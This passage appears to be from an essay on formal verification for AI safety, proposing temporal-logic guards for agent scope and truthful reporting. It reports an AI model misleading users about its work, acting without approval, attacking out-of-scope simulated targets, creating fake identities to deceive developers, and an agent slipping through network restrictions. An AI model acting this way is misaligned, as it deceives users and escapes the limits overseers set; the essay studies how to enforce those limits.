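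Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal verification will not soon guarantee that AI is safe in the physical world. A proof applies to a symbolic model, and he doubts that anyone will have models and data good enough to prove, for example, that a given piece of DNA is harmless to people. A more powerful verifier would not help, because the missing part is knowledge of biology. A proof about a household robot relies on assumptions about wheels and door sensors, but these broader proofs would need assumptions about cells, markets and human decisions.

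Supporters can reply that a safety specification need not define everything people value. A power grid operator could let an AI system propose settings and accept only those that a checker proves will keep voltages within limits. The physics is well understood, and the specification is short. This is a good argument for formal goals in engineered systems, but it doesn't show that anyone could write such a specification for a general assistant with internet access, the kind of agent whose goals now cause concern.

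### Could "stay within scope" be a formula?

GPT-6.1 Astra is a practical test case for inspectable goals. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 but cancelled the release after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports two failings that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described to the Wall Street Journal. The model sometimes misled users about what it had done, and sometimes carried on without asking them, even using outside tools when that could be risky.

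Much of the second failing could be written in LTL:

`G(tool_call -> tool_allowed) AND G(contacts_host -> host_allowed) AND G(needs_approval -> approved)`

A guard could enforce this on every call. If `approved` stayed true after a single "yes", it would permit every later action, so the program that supplies the labels must match each approval to a particular action. The AISI tests had a similar rule that anything not listed as in scope was out of bounds. Eastern Eye reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked simulated targets despite this rule. With OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off, it completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A guard that checked every connection against the list could have stopped contact with unlisted targets, regardless of how the model interpreted its permissions.

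These figures do not flatly contradict OpenAI's finding that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's evaluations covered a wider range of work, and AISI notes that awareness of the simulation may have affected some of the behaviour. But the figures show that a model can do well on average and still commit serious violations in one domain, which is a reason to enforce the boundary separately.

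Other parts of the problem are hard to express as a formula. In the same tests, Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts. Posting a comment may be an allowed action on an allowed site, so the breach lies in its purpose, and there is no simple detector for `deceptive`. The guard also has to monitor every channel. In another incident, the rule against outside contact was clear enough, but an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

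An agent that gives up can also satisfy a scope formula. According to Digital Trends, GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between respecting boundaries and persisting when work gets hard. Adding `G(blocked -> F asked_user)` would require the agent to ask for help after a refusal. It would still be a matter of judgement how many refusals justify interrupting the user, and whether a different permitted route is a sensible alternative or a way round the user's wishes.

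For the misleading reports, an engineer might write `NOT claims_tests_passed W tests_passed`, which has the same form and the same weakness as the kitchen rule. After one successful test run the rule no longer applies, so the agent could break the code and repeat the claim. `G(claims_tests_passed -> latest_tests_passed)` instead requires the latest tests to have passed every time the agent makes the claim, and a program can check this against the log. Checking the claim "I did only what you asked" would require a proposition for what the user had in mind, which logs don't contain.
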